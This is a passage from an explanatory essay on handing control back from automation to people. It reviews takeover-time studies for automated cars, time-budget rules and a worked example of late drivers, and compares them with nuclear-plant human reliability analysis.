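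A larger study reached a gloomier conclusion about hand-flying. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual instrument approach, and its full title includes the claim that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills". Both results could be true, because a pilot can become less precise without straying far enough to count as an error in Casner's scoring. Casner and colleagues also found some rustiness and recommended more practice.

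They also warn that their result may not hold if future pilots get less manual training. Bainbridge had the same worry in 1983 about plants whose operators had learned by running them manually, since the next generation of operators would not have those skills. The worry presumably also applies to people who learn to drive in cars that do most of the steering.

### Who is doing what

Mode confusion occurs when someone is mistaken about what the automation is currently doing. In Montgomery's first experiment, participants who controlled every switch themselves made mode errors on 1.4 per cent of the automated screen updates. The error rate rose to 6.1 per cent when the computer turned the automation on, and to 9.4 per cent when it turned it both on and off.

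The extra errors more likely arose because the computer merely informed people of changes. Those errors disappeared once participants made the switch themselves after a signal. Montgomery doubted that frequent switching was the cause, because another condition that should have caused more switching did not cause more errors.

These mistakes were harmless because the computer was already looking after the gauges. The opposite mistake, which Montgomery did not count, is more dangerous on a road. A driver who thinks the car is still braking may wait for it to slow down and use up most of the distance to the cones.

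Sharing control can cause trouble even when the person knows that the automation is on. When Casner's pilots abandoned a landing, their odds of straying from an assigned speed were nine times as high if they steered by hand and left engine power to the autothrottle as when they controlled both themselves. Casner and colleagues thought the pace of this phase might have overwhelmed the pilots. But the pilots had also missed speeds and altitudes earlier in the flight, and Casner and colleagues suggested that the autothrottle, or the pilots' understanding of it, might be at fault when it worked without the autopilot. A car that returns the steering but keeps control of the speed would divide the work similarly.

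### When the alarm sounds

A sudden alarm can startle someone into reacting involuntarily before they understand it. Bainbridge cites research showing that operators take time to shift from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment. Bainbridge adds that a mass of flashing red lights confuses more than it helps.

One of Casner and colleagues' tests shows how pilots responded to an urgent warning in a confusing situation, though the study did not measure startle. The researchers made all the airspeed readings wrong at once, a problem similar to the one on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the control column began to shake, warning of an approaching stall. Fourteen lowered the nose in response to the first warning, but only five added power. Half the pilots resolved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the other eight had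 between four and 13.

Most pilots made a correct first move, but many then struggled. Some may have been startled, but uncertainty about their speed could explain the difficulty on its own. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session tended to receive more warnings, with a correlation of 0.76. Those who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the others, possibly because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

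For a driver, the equivalent danger is braking or swerving as soon as the chime sounds, before looking at the road behind.

### Giving people some of the work back

If people lose attention and skill because the machine does the work, one remedy is to give them back some of that work before anything goes wrong. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. Some operators evidently wanted manual control. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

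In *adaptive automation*, the division of work between person and machine changes during operation according to conditions such as the person's workload or performance. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a form of it in 1996 with participants who performed three simulated flight tasks, one of which, engine monitoring, could be automated. Montgomery reports that participants detected more errors when the system briefly returned engine monitoring to them, based on their performance, than when it stayed automated throughout.

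In Montgomery's own experiments, adjusting for both overload and underload gave essentially no performance advantage. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the monitoring periods lasted less than ten minutes, probably too short for attention to decline. O'Hara and Higgins reviewed a wider range of studies and found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. They found more limited evidence that it helped operators recognise and recover from automation failures.

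People may get little practice if they choose when to take back control. In Montgomery's first experiment, the gauges stayed automatic for an average of 53 screen updates if participants chose when to take them back, and for 30 if the computer returned them. However, the automatic returns caused more mode errors. The signal used in the second experiment is a reasonable compromise, since the computer picks the moment and the person makes the change.

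Periodic manual control carries some risk because each return to it is another handoff, so it makes sense to schedule it for a quiet stretch of road and to check that the driver is ready. Bainbridge also warned against making the computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting it. An announced practice period avoids that problem.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

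Researchers disagree about whether the harm grows as machines take on more of the work. Those who think it does call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. It rests largely on a 2014 meta-analysis by several of them, which pooled 18 studies that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree means the machine does more within a stage of the work or takes on later stages, for example by choosing an action as well as analysing the situation.

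In the meta-analysis, a higher degree of automation went with better performance while the automation worked (an overall rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance by hand after it failed (−0.34) and lower situation awareness (−0.29). The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them choose what to do.

The lumberjack model predicts that people with more automation perform worse when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, considered the evidence for this weak in complex work and tested the prediction in a full-scope control-room simulator. Expert nuclear operators tested the plant's pressure-relief equipment using a computerised procedure system, and the experimenters compared its three degrees of automation with manual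 work. During the scenario, a valve failed to close. Operators with more automation did not perform worse, and their situation awareness was better on the measure used. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

Their scepticism was not new. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) gave a talk titled *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, with the subtitle "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment". In a response to another researcher, they wrote that human-factors models had proved of little use in predicting results over twenty years of realistic simulator studies.

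Wickens and colleagues make the good objection that the automation studied in the nuclear experiment never failed. The valve was part of the plant, and the procedure system kept helping the crew deal with it, so more help might well improve their performance. The experiment also did not measure performance in routine conditions, so it could test only part of the predicted trade-off.

They also question the other measurements. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important, but someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings also showed a reliable trend towards more out-of-the-loop problems with higher automation, as the lumberjack model predicts.

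Wickens and colleagues accept, however, that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces. Experts working in crews might cope better than laboratory volunteers because they know the system and can catch one another's mistakes. Casner's experiment suggests that expertise does not protect people completely. Professional pilots made serious errors when they lost their navigation computer and warning system, although their copilots had been told not to volunteer help. The experiment did not compare pilots used to different degrees of automation, so it cannot settle the dispute.

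A takeover request in a car is closer to the situation in the laboratory studies than in the nuclear one, because the automation that has been doing the work is about to stop. The nuclear result is more relevant to a car that returns the steering but keeps other aids running, such as collision warnings and emergency braking, because its driver would still have help with the roadworks.

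## How long do people need to take back control?

The driver at the roadworks has to put the phone down, work out what the traffic is doing and steer into another lane. Researchers have timed similar takeovers in well over a hundred experiments, with individual results ranging from under two seconds to more than 25. Some of that spread reflects real differences between drivers and situations, and some comes from when the experimenters stopped timing and how much time they allowed.

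### Where the clock stops

Drivers put their hands on the wheel before they deliberately steer or brake. In an experiment that Gold and Bengler reported in 2014, drivers who were five seconds from a hazard touched the wheel 1.5 seconds after the takeover request on average, and drivers who were seven seconds away touched it after 1.8 seconds. *Take over!*, a 2013 paper by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, used the same two time budgets but measured the time to a clear steering or braking input, which averaged 2.10 and 2.89 seconds. The two extra seconds therefore delayed the first touch by 0.3 seconds and the first deliberate input by 0.8, presumably because drivers with more time spent some of it looking and deciding.

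*Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* allowed drivers five seconds, because earlier work had found this enough to start a response, and stopped timing when they pressed a button. Five seconds may well be enough for that, but starting a response is only part of taking back control.

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied what happens after the driver has control. Their simulator switched the automation off either at regular intervals or once the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time. The second method is roughly the reverse of a guard, since it returns control to people because they are not looking. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British driverless-car project, reports that at 70 mph drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car in its lane with either method. The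 car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

Drivers can avoid a crash in much less than 40 seconds, as Gold's participants did when they swerved around an obstacle. But the 40-second figure is a reason not to treat the first turn of the wheel as the end of the handoff. The imaginary driver at the roadworks was driving steadily nine seconds after the chime, which now looks optimistic.

Different factors also seem to affect the early and late parts of a takeover. The 30 participants in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* took 3.12 seconds on average to react. Visibility, the gap to the car in front and that car's acceleration made no significant difference to this time. The gap and the acceleration did affect how long participants then took to bring the car under control, so measuring only reaction times would have made the situation on the road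 seem unimportant.

### Five seconds or seven

Gold and colleagues studied how early a car must ask a distracted driver to take over. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator, told them that the automation was flawless and gave them a visually demanding task on a tablet. The car drove at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. After about 14 minutes that vehicle swerved away, revealing a crash, and the takeover request sounded at the same moment. Half the drivers were five seconds from the crash when the request sounded, and the other half were seven seconds away. The middle lane was free, but they had to look to know that. A second group came upon the same crash while driving manually, with no warning sound.

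The five-second group braked after 2.06 seconds on average and steered after 2.27, while the seven-second group took 3.10 and 3.65 seconds. The five-second group reacted faster but did worse. Three of its drivers made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder, and the group checked its mirrors less. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lane, so several of these successful takeovers could have ended in collisions if there had been a car in the blind spot.

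A short time budget can produce a fast but poor takeover because the time needed to move a hand or foot is hard to shorten, so the driver spends less time looking and deciding. Gold and colleagues interpret heavy use of the brake similarly, suggesting that a driver who doesn't yet know whether the next lane is free slows down to gain time, regardless of what is following behind.

They also measured the car's strongest acceleration, in any direction, after the request. It averaged 6.81 metres per second squared in the five-second group and 5.67 in the seven-second group, compared with 2.89 and 1.78 respectively among the manual drivers. The difference between the two automated groups was not statistically significant, and after exclusions they contained only 15 and 13 drivers. There is stronger evidence that both groups handled the car much more roughly than people who had been driving all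 along.

Later experiments nevertheless usually used a budget of seven seconds. Gold and colleagues' work is an odd basis for that figure, since they reported that the effects of automation were still visible at seven seconds.

### When nobody is in a hurry

Most takeovers in a mature system would be routine, such as leaving the motorway at the planned exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) noticed that researchers had concentrated on emergencies. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, they asked 26 drivers to resume control when nothing was wrong. The drivers either watched the system or read a newspaper until the system prompted them.

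Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph. During the slowest takeover, the car would have travelled about 800 metres, more than the distance between the chime and the cones in the roadworks example. Drivers with a newspaper took longer, and their times varied more. The drivers also knew that a request was coming, because requests arrived at random intervals of only 30 to 45 seconds, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*.

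The driver who took 25.7 seconds had no reason to hurry and might have braked within two seconds for a stopped lorry, so the figure doesn't show how long that driver needed. The experiment measured what drivers do when left to choose, so its results apply to planned exits but not to emergencies. Eriksson and Stanton object to the opposite error of applying lead times from emergency studies to routine handovers. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports their advice that designers plan for the range of times as well as the average.

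### What 129 studies show together

The largest attempt to combine such results is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019). It covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants and uses 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. The overall average was 2.72 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment, looked for correlations across experiments, and then fitted a statistical model that combined both. The within-experiment comparisons are easiest to interpret because the experimenters changed one thing and held the rest constant.

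| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
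| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound each rest on five studies or fewer, and the others are better supported. Using a handheld phone adds more than a second to the takeover time, while looking at a fixed screen adds about a third of a second, so it matters whether the driver at the roadworks is reading messages on the phone or on the dashboard. Zhang and colleagues recommend forbidding handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

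Age made no consistent difference, even though reactions slow as people get older. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover time depends more on motivation than on biological limits. A cautious older driver may respond promptly, while a younger one may finish reading a paragraph first. The same idea explains the top row of the table, since drivers with more time use some of it to check the mirrors and adjust their seating position. A longer takeover time can therefore mean a better takeover, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should not treat a low average takeover time as a goal in itself.

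### Why the slow end stretches so far

The 520 averages cluster between about two and three seconds, with a thin tail reaching 19.79 seconds, so the distribution is right-skewed. One reason is that takeover times have a lower limit but no comparable upper limit. A person needs time to perceive the signal and move a limb, and the fastest average was 0.69 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also found that their model fitted best when it predicted the logarithm of takeover time, which means that each condition multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed delay. The model predicts an average of 2.15 seconds for a driver who has a visual task, hears the request and faces an urgent hazard with no other traffic to consider. Holding a device multiplies that time by 1.26, having to allow for other traffic by 1.20, and low urgency by 1.59. A driver with all three would take about 5.2 seconds on average,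 compared with 4.4 if the separate delays were added. A few conditions that each seem minor can therefore make some drivers take much longer than most.

The experiments' designs help explain the extremes. In one study, participants had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. The 19.79 seconds came from participants who had a 60-second countdown, so even this group used only a third of its time.

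Individual drivers vary more than these averages suggest, because an average doesn't show how slow the slowest driver was. (Liang and colleagues at Delft wrongly describe the 520 figures as single takeovers.) Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers tended to differ more in conditions with longer average times, with a correlation of 0.82, which makes it harder to predict how long the next driver will take in those conditions.

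They decline to recommend a safe time budget on this evidence. Whether cars crash depends on the slowest responses, and an average is a poor guide to how a driver who has fallen asleep will respond.

### Takeovers on real roads

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. The main on-road record is a 2019 study by Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, which covers 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. The average time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, depending on the manufacturer. Liang and colleagues, who summarise the study in their 2026 review, calculate an overall figure of 1.14 seconds.

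That is less than half the average in Zhang's collection. Real danger may make people quicker, but the people in these cars were trained test drivers whose job was to watch the automation and intervene. The overall average is also so near the bottom of the range that the slowest manufacturer can have supplied at most about 14 per cent of the cases, so the figure mostly describes the quicker fleets. It is a reasonable estimate for an attentive professional, but a poor one for the customer who buys the finished car.

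### From takeover time to time budget

In their review, Liang and colleagues try to turn this record into a rule for how much time a car should give the driver. They searched two academic databases for articles published between 2010 and 2025, found 277 records, and kept 100 after removing duplicates and studies on other subjects. They took their framework from the six reviews among the 100, including Zhang's, and filled it in with the other studies. Because others had already calculated average effects, they focused on how takeover time, time budget and takeover quality depend on one another.

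Their main conclusion is that no fixed budget can suit everyone. They propose an adaptive one:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The car would estimate how long this driver will need in this situation and add a margin for the manoeuvre. Mercedes-Benz instead gives its drivers a fixed ten seconds.

The size of the buffer can be estimated from ten studies that recommended a time budget. Subtracting the takeover time from the budget in each study leaves an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. So more than two thirds of a sensible budget would come after the driver has taken control. This is useful to know because the field has mostly tried to make people respond faster.

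The six-second average is less reliable than it looks. Eight of the 11 studies in the review's table of recommendations recommended a budget at least as long as the longest one they had tested. An experimenter who compares four seconds with seven and finds seven better will recommend seven, even if nine would have been better still. One study that tested budgets of up to 15 seconds and recommended 15 contributes a buffer of almost 12 seconds to the average. Without that study, the average falls to 5.3 seconds.

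### The Delft buffer experiment

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, the same three researchers, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), tested 57 people aged 18 to 72 in a fixed simulator at Delft University of Technology. The simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. When it was seven seconds from a collision scene, it beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" The driver had to pull out, pass the scene and return to the right-hand lane.

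Each participant did this nine times, once for each combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three versions of a memory task called an n-back. In this task, the participant watches a box move around a screen and presses a button when its position matches the one *n* steps earlier. A higher *n* makes the task harder. The experimenters varied the order of the scenarios to limit the effect of practice.

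The researchers recorded the shortest time to collision (how long the car would have taken to hit something at its current speed), the hardest braking and the largest steering angle. After each takeover, participants also rated their own performance, the risk they had felt and whether they had wanted more time.

Denser traffic made all six measures worse. A harder memory task worsened three of them, leaving drivers less satisfied, making them feel more at risk and reducing the smallest time to collision. It had no significant effect on braking, steering or whether drivers thought they had enough time. This doesn't show that distraction is harmless, because the memory task occupies the mind more than the hands, and a phone occupies both. But it does suggest that a car setting a time budget should give the surrounding traffic at least as much weight as what the driver has been doing. The car's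 outward-facing sensors already measure that traffic.

Everyone took over without a crash. Drivers with a buffer of five or six seconds did best overall. They were the most satisfied, felt almost no risk and braked more gently. Steering and time to collision did not differ significantly between buffers of four, five and six seconds, so the fifth and sixth seconds mainly made the takeover more comfortable and the braking smoother.

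The experimenters did not assign these buffers. Everyone had seven seconds, so a driver with a six-second buffer was one who took over in about one second. Such drivers may have been more alert or more skilled, or may have met an empty road, so giving a slow driver six seconds after takeover might not produce the same calm manoeuvre. Li and colleagues did set the buffer in advance, at three, four, five or six seconds, in a 2021 experiment that both Delft papers cite. Four seconds was the shortest buffer that met their target for collisions, and participants liked it best.

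Liang and colleagues split the buffer into two parts. The safety buffer is the time the driver spends on the evasive manoeuvre, and the comfort buffer is the time that remains before the car reaches the hazard. Drivers whose manoeuvre took less than a second tended to make it abruptly, so Liang and colleagues suggest a safety buffer of at least one second. A longer comfort buffer significantly affected only braking.

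Participants generally wanted more than seven seconds, and slower ones wanted more than quick ones. A straight line fits the group medians well:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

The driver at the roadworks took five seconds, so would want about 10.4 seconds, and had 18. Liang and colleagues then simplified the preferences into a rule for an adaptive system, which adds a buffer of 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to three seconds and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. The rule's errors in matching drivers' stated preferences were 13 to 16 per cent smaller than those of the fixed seven seconds. However, the preferences came from the same experiment that produced the rule, and no participant drove with an adaptive budget.

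The rule can also give a slower driver less time than a faster one. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds would receive 9.25 seconds in total, while one with a prediction of 3.1 seconds would receive 8.40. A production car should not do this, but a smoother formula would easily fix it. Prediction errors are a harder problem, because underestimating a driver's takeover time gives less time to someone who needs more.

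### Can a driver have too much time?

In their review, Liang and colleagues argue that a time budget can be too long as well as too short. Outcomes would improve steeply as the budget grows past the driver's takeover time, reach a peak and then decline gently. They propose this inverted U for other researchers to test and have not measured it.

A takeover request that comes too early may look like a false alarm. The driver hears the chime, looks up and sees an open road. They may then go back to the phone and be no better prepared when the hazard appears. A driver who has had several such warnings might also stop taking them seriously.

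This is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. Both Delft papers cite Huang and Pitts (2022) for the false-alarm point. Huang and Pitts compared budgets of four and seven seconds and recommended seven, so they did not test a budget that most people would call long. The Delft experiment couldn't show a decline either, because its buffers could not exceed seven seconds.

Other studies tried longer times. Wan and Wu (2018) tested time budgets from three to 60 seconds and judged ten acceptable, because longer ones brought no significant gain in safety. In a 2025 study of two-stage warnings, participants were most satisfied with a gap of seven seconds between the first and second warning, and with nine seconds they turned more of their attention back to the other task. But Yin and Pan (2020) found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. These results fit a benefit of extra time that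 levels off at around ten seconds better than one that clearly declines. How long is too long probably depends on whether the driver can see a reason for the request. A request 45 seconds before a motorway exit is easier to understand than one 45 seconds before a lane closure the driver can't see.

Speed complicates the picture further. Tanshi and Söffker (2022) found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

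A two-stage warning is one way to give drivers time to look around without having them mistake the first signal for an emergency. The first signal means "get ready" and the second means "act". The drawback is that drivers have to remember which signal is which.

### Who is missing from the data

Nearly all these figures come from simulators. Participants may respond more slowly than they would on a road because nobody can get hurt, but they may also respond faster because they know the experiment is about takeovers. In 92 of the 129 studies in Zhang's collection, the same people took part in more than one condition, and drivers were about a second faster the second time. The Delft participants had ten minutes of practice and then nine requests, each within a minute of the automation starting. An owner whose car has driven itself for three months without a takeover request is more like a first-time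 participant, and probably slower than most of them. Zhang and colleagues think simulator studies can still show what makes people faster or slower, even if the number of seconds is wrong.

Studies occasionally include tired drivers. Feldhütter and colleagues gave fatigued and alert drivers five seconds to take over, and the fatigued ones braked harder, chose worse paths and ran a higher risk of crashing. In a few other experiments, participants closed their eyes, which delayed their response by more than a second. But closing your eyes on request is very different from being asleep, and hardly anyone has timed people who were asleep, let alone someone having a stroke or a seizure.

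The averages also leave out participants in some of the experiments who never took over, because they had no takeover time to record. Zhang and colleagues note that their figures are too low for this reason. What the car does at the deadline matters most for these participants.

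## Why does a longer deadline not remove the need for a guard?

A longer deadline gives slow drivers more time to take over, but it does nothing for a driver who has fainted. While the car waits, it also uses up road that it may need for stopping.

### Slow drivers and absent drivers

A worked example shows how much waiting can achieve. Its inputs are illustrative: they are roughly in line with the takeover experiments but not fitted to any of them. Suppose takeover times are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a spread (sigma) of 0.6. Half of drivers then take over within 2.5 seconds, and about two thirds take between 1.4 and 4.6 seconds. The share who need more than *t* seconds is

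1 − Φ(ln(*t* / 2.5) / 0.6)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Ten seconds is four times the median. The logarithm of 4 is 1.39, dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, and 1.0 per cent of a bell curve lies more than 2.31 standard deviations above the middle. So 1.0 per cent of drivers need more than ten seconds. The same calculation gives 4.3 per cent for seven seconds.

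We now also assume that 0.5 per cent of drivers never respond, for example because they are asleep or ill. The table shows what happens in 10,000 takeover requests.

| Window | Late drivers | Drivers who never respond | Total with no driver at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1,234 | 50 | 1,284 (12.8%) |
| 7 s | 429 | 50 | 479 (4.8%) |
| 10 s | 104 | 50 | 154 (1.5%) |
| 15 s | 14 | 50 | 64 (0.64%) |
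| 20 s | 3 | 50 | 53 (0.53%) |
| 30 s | fewer than 1 | 50 | 50 (0.50%) |

Extending the deadline from seven seconds to ten gives 325 more drivers time to take over, but extending it from 20 to 30 helps only about three more. At least 50 drivers will fail to take over however long the deadline is, and only a safe default can deal with those cases.

The table also shows that the longer a driver stays silent, the less likely they are ever to respond. About one in ten drivers who are still silent after seven seconds will never respond. After ten seconds the share is a third, and after 20 seconds it is 95 per cent. A car that releases control at a late deadline is therefore nearly always releasing it to someone who cannot drive.

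The exact figures depend on the sigma and on the share of drivers assumed never to respond. The review by Liang and colleagues tabulates 28 groups of drivers, whose results correspond to sigmas between about 0.26 and 0.56. A sigma of 0.6 is a little wide for any one group but reasonable for a mixture of drivers and situations. With a sigma of 0.8, 4.2 per cent of drivers would be late at ten seconds and 0.47 per cent at 20. The 0.5 per cent who never respond is closer to a guess, since experimenters have tended to leave such people out of their averages. If the true figure were a tenth of that, 500 in every million requests would still go unanswered, however long the deadline.

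The example may also overstate the benefit of a longer window, because drivers who have more time tend to use it. If lengthening the window from seven seconds to ten raised the median takeover time from 2.5 to 3.5 seconds, 4.0 per cent of drivers would still be late, barely fewer than the 4.3 per cent who were late with the seven-second window. Drivers who can see a countdown would probably hurry towards the end, so the longer window may help more than in this calculation.

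Lengthening an unguarded deadline reduces the number of cars left with nobody in control, but doesn't eliminate them. With a ten-second deadline, 154 requests in 10,000 still end that way. A guard with a safe default doesn't make drivers respond faster, but it ends those 154 requests in a controlled stop. In 104 of them, the driver would have taken over a little later, so the stop was arguably unnecessary. Lengthening a guarded deadline is still worthwhile because it reduces the number of unnecessary stops, and a stationary car on a motorway is dangerous.

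### How long the car can afford to wait

The road sets an upper limit on the window. If the car must be able to stop before the hazard when nobody responds, then

detection time + window + time to complete the safe default ≤ time to the hazard

Detection time is how long the car takes to recognise the problem and issue the request.

A car travelling at 130 km/h waits ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared (the wait and the braking rate both come from UN rules for automated cars). It travels 361 metres while it waits and another 163 metres while it brakes, a total of about 524 metres in 19 seconds. Each second of detection time beforehand adds 36 metres.

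The 19 seconds need careful handling. A car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed, whereas a time budget assumes that the speed stays constant. At a constant 130 km/h, 524 metres takes only 14.5 seconds. It is easier to avoid this confusion by working in distances:

*v* × (detection time + window) + *v*² / 2*a* ≤ distance to the hazard

where *v* is the speed and *a* the braking rate. At the imaginary roadworks, the car issued its request 600 metres away at 120 km/h. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it could afford to wait up to 13.8 seconds, so the ten-second window fits. A 20-second window, which would catch nearly all the slow drivers, does not fit, because the car would reach the cones after 18.

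Suppose the car is travelling at 130 km/h and can first detect a hazard at 200 metres, perhaps because a lorry was hiding it. Stopping takes 163 metres, which leaves 37. The car covers that distance in about one second, which has to be enough time both to detect the hazard and to wait for the driver. The table shows the same calculation at lower speeds, with the share of drivers who would not have taken over in time if detection were instant.

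| Speed | Stopping distance | Longest possible window | Drivers who miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 35 m | 9.9 s | 1.6% |
| 80 km/h | 62 m | 6.2 s | 6.9% |
| 100 km/h | 96 m | 3.7 s | 26% |
| 130 km/h | 163 m | 1.0 s | 93% |

Braking twice as hard, close to the limit of the tyres, would extend the window at 130 km/h to 3.3 seconds, but a third of drivers would still miss it.

If the designers kept the ten-second window anyway, the car would reach the hazard after 5.5 seconds, before the deadline. If the software checked the guard only at the deadline, it would check too late. The deadline has to come early enough for the safe default to work, and for a hazard this close, that leaves almost no time to ask a human to take over.

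One solution is to drive more slowly. A car whose sensors reach only 200 metres ahead can fit a ten-second window and a full stop into that distance at just under 60 km/h. Another solution is to start slowing down when the request sounds instead of when the window closes. In the takeover Liang and colleagues outline, the system issues the request and begins fallback actions such as deceleration. Braking at only 1 metre per second squared during the ten-second window would cut the total distance at 130 km/h from 524 metres to 396. But drivers who were about to take over anyway would get a car that is already slowing, perhaps with a lorry close behind.

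The limit matters less for requests that the car can plan. Its map shows where the motorway exit is, so it can easily make the request 524 metres ahead. The limit is a problem for hazards that the car has to detect with its own sensors.

### The same comparison in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers also compare the time people need with the time they have. In a fire, for example, operators may have to leave the control room and close a valve by hand before the reactor's cooling suffers. EPRI and NRC's *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* (2012), written jointly by an electricity industry research institute and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, set out the calculation:

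- Time available is the time from the start of the event until the action would no longer help, minus the delay before operators acknowledge the alarm or other cue.
- Time required is the time to recognise what to do plus the time to do it.
- Time margin is the time available minus the time required, as a percentage of the time required.

Under the guidelines, analysts should collect a range of times and use the slow end where time is short. In one example, the quickest operators align a valve in 15 to 20 minutes, but 65 crews have all done it within 35 minutes, so the analyst should use 35.

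An action can pass this comparison and still be unreliable. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) calls an action feasible if people can perform it in the time available, even if they succeed only one time in three. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under varying conditions. Plants therefore need extra time for whatever a drill leaves out, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel or water on the floor.

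The NRC does not require a fixed amount of extra time. While drafting a rule on these actions in 2004, it looked for data to support a standard margin but found none it could use. An existing industry standard gave response times, but the NRC judged its data limited, too broad and without a clear technical basis, so it convened six experts instead.

One example the panel worked through was a 24-minute drill in which two operators isolate part of a cooling system. Each expert estimated how long the same work would take in a real fire, and the totals ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. They disagreed most about closing a single valve, which took four minutes in the drill and which they estimated would take between five and 14 minutes in a fire. They eventually agreed that the time available should be at least twice the time measured in the drill.

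Doubling covers every total in that example, although some panel members had considered much larger margins after earlier examples. The NRC later abandoned the rule. It published the panel's work as an illustration of how to think about uncertainty and warned that plants need not always show a factor of two. The factor of two is the careful judgement of six people who knew nuclear plants well, and nobody has tested it against real fires.

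The panel's factor of two would not transfer to cars. Doubling the median takeover time in the lognormal example gives a five-second window, which 12 per cent of drivers would miss, not counting those who never respond. This comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, which assumed a trained crew and a drill based on the worst credible conditions. But even a driver with twice the time needed can fail to take over. The driver at the roadworks had 18 seconds and needed nine to reach the open lane and steady the car, a margin of 100 per cent, but a sleeping driver could have missed the same deadline.

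Engineers can also estimate the probability that a crew responds too late, using a *time-reliability correlation*. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a version called HCR/ORE, which draws on simulator experiments. Its formula for the probability that a crew fails to respond in time has the same form as the one for drivers:

P = 1 − Φ(ln(*T*w / *T*½) / σ)

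Here *T*½ is the crew's median response time, σ is the spread of response times, and *T*w is the time left to recognise the problem and decide what to do, after subtracting the time needed for the physical work.

Dougherty and Fragola (1988), in *Foundations for a time reliability correlation system to quantify human reliability*, multiplied the lognormal response time by a second lognormal variable, which represents uncertainty about the model itself. This sensible precaution makes a large difference in the tail. If the driver example had a model uncertainty with a sigma of 0.4, the combined sigma would be √(0.6² + 0.4²), or 0.72, and the share of late drivers at ten seconds would rise from 1.0 to 2.7 per cent.

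However, Dougherty and Fragola took their first variable from the times of *successful* responses, so it leaves out people who never respond, as the driving averages do. Nuclear analysts do sometimes set a different kind of floor. When they multiply the failure probabilities of several actions and get an implausibly small number, they may replace it with a minimum value.

NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) raises a related problem with simple correlations, which treat time as the underlying cause of every failure to respond. More time may not help an operator who has misdiagnosed a fault. The NRC therefore considers these correlations inappropriate on their own when an analyst needs to know why people fail.

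The data are also far removed from real accidents. When researchers compared another nuclear method with operators' simulator examinations, the NRC report warned that the comparison supported no direct inference about how operators perform in accidents. Data are still scarce. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) presented a newer method, and the NRC then paid a national laboratory to evaluate parts of the method's technical basis. The laboratory again relied on experts to study the probability that an operator needs more time than is available.

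Operators at a nuclear plant have more time than a driver on a motorway, and they are not the only protection. The NRC regards a few tens of minutes as short, and doubts that a simple comparison of times can always settle such cases. The rule that the NRC (2005) proposed and later dropped would have let plants rely on manual actions only if the fire area also had detectors and an automatic fire suppression system, which would work on the fire while the operators acted.

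### Fitting the time to the driver

A car could also use the adaptive budget that Liang and colleagues propose, a predicted takeover time plus a buffer.

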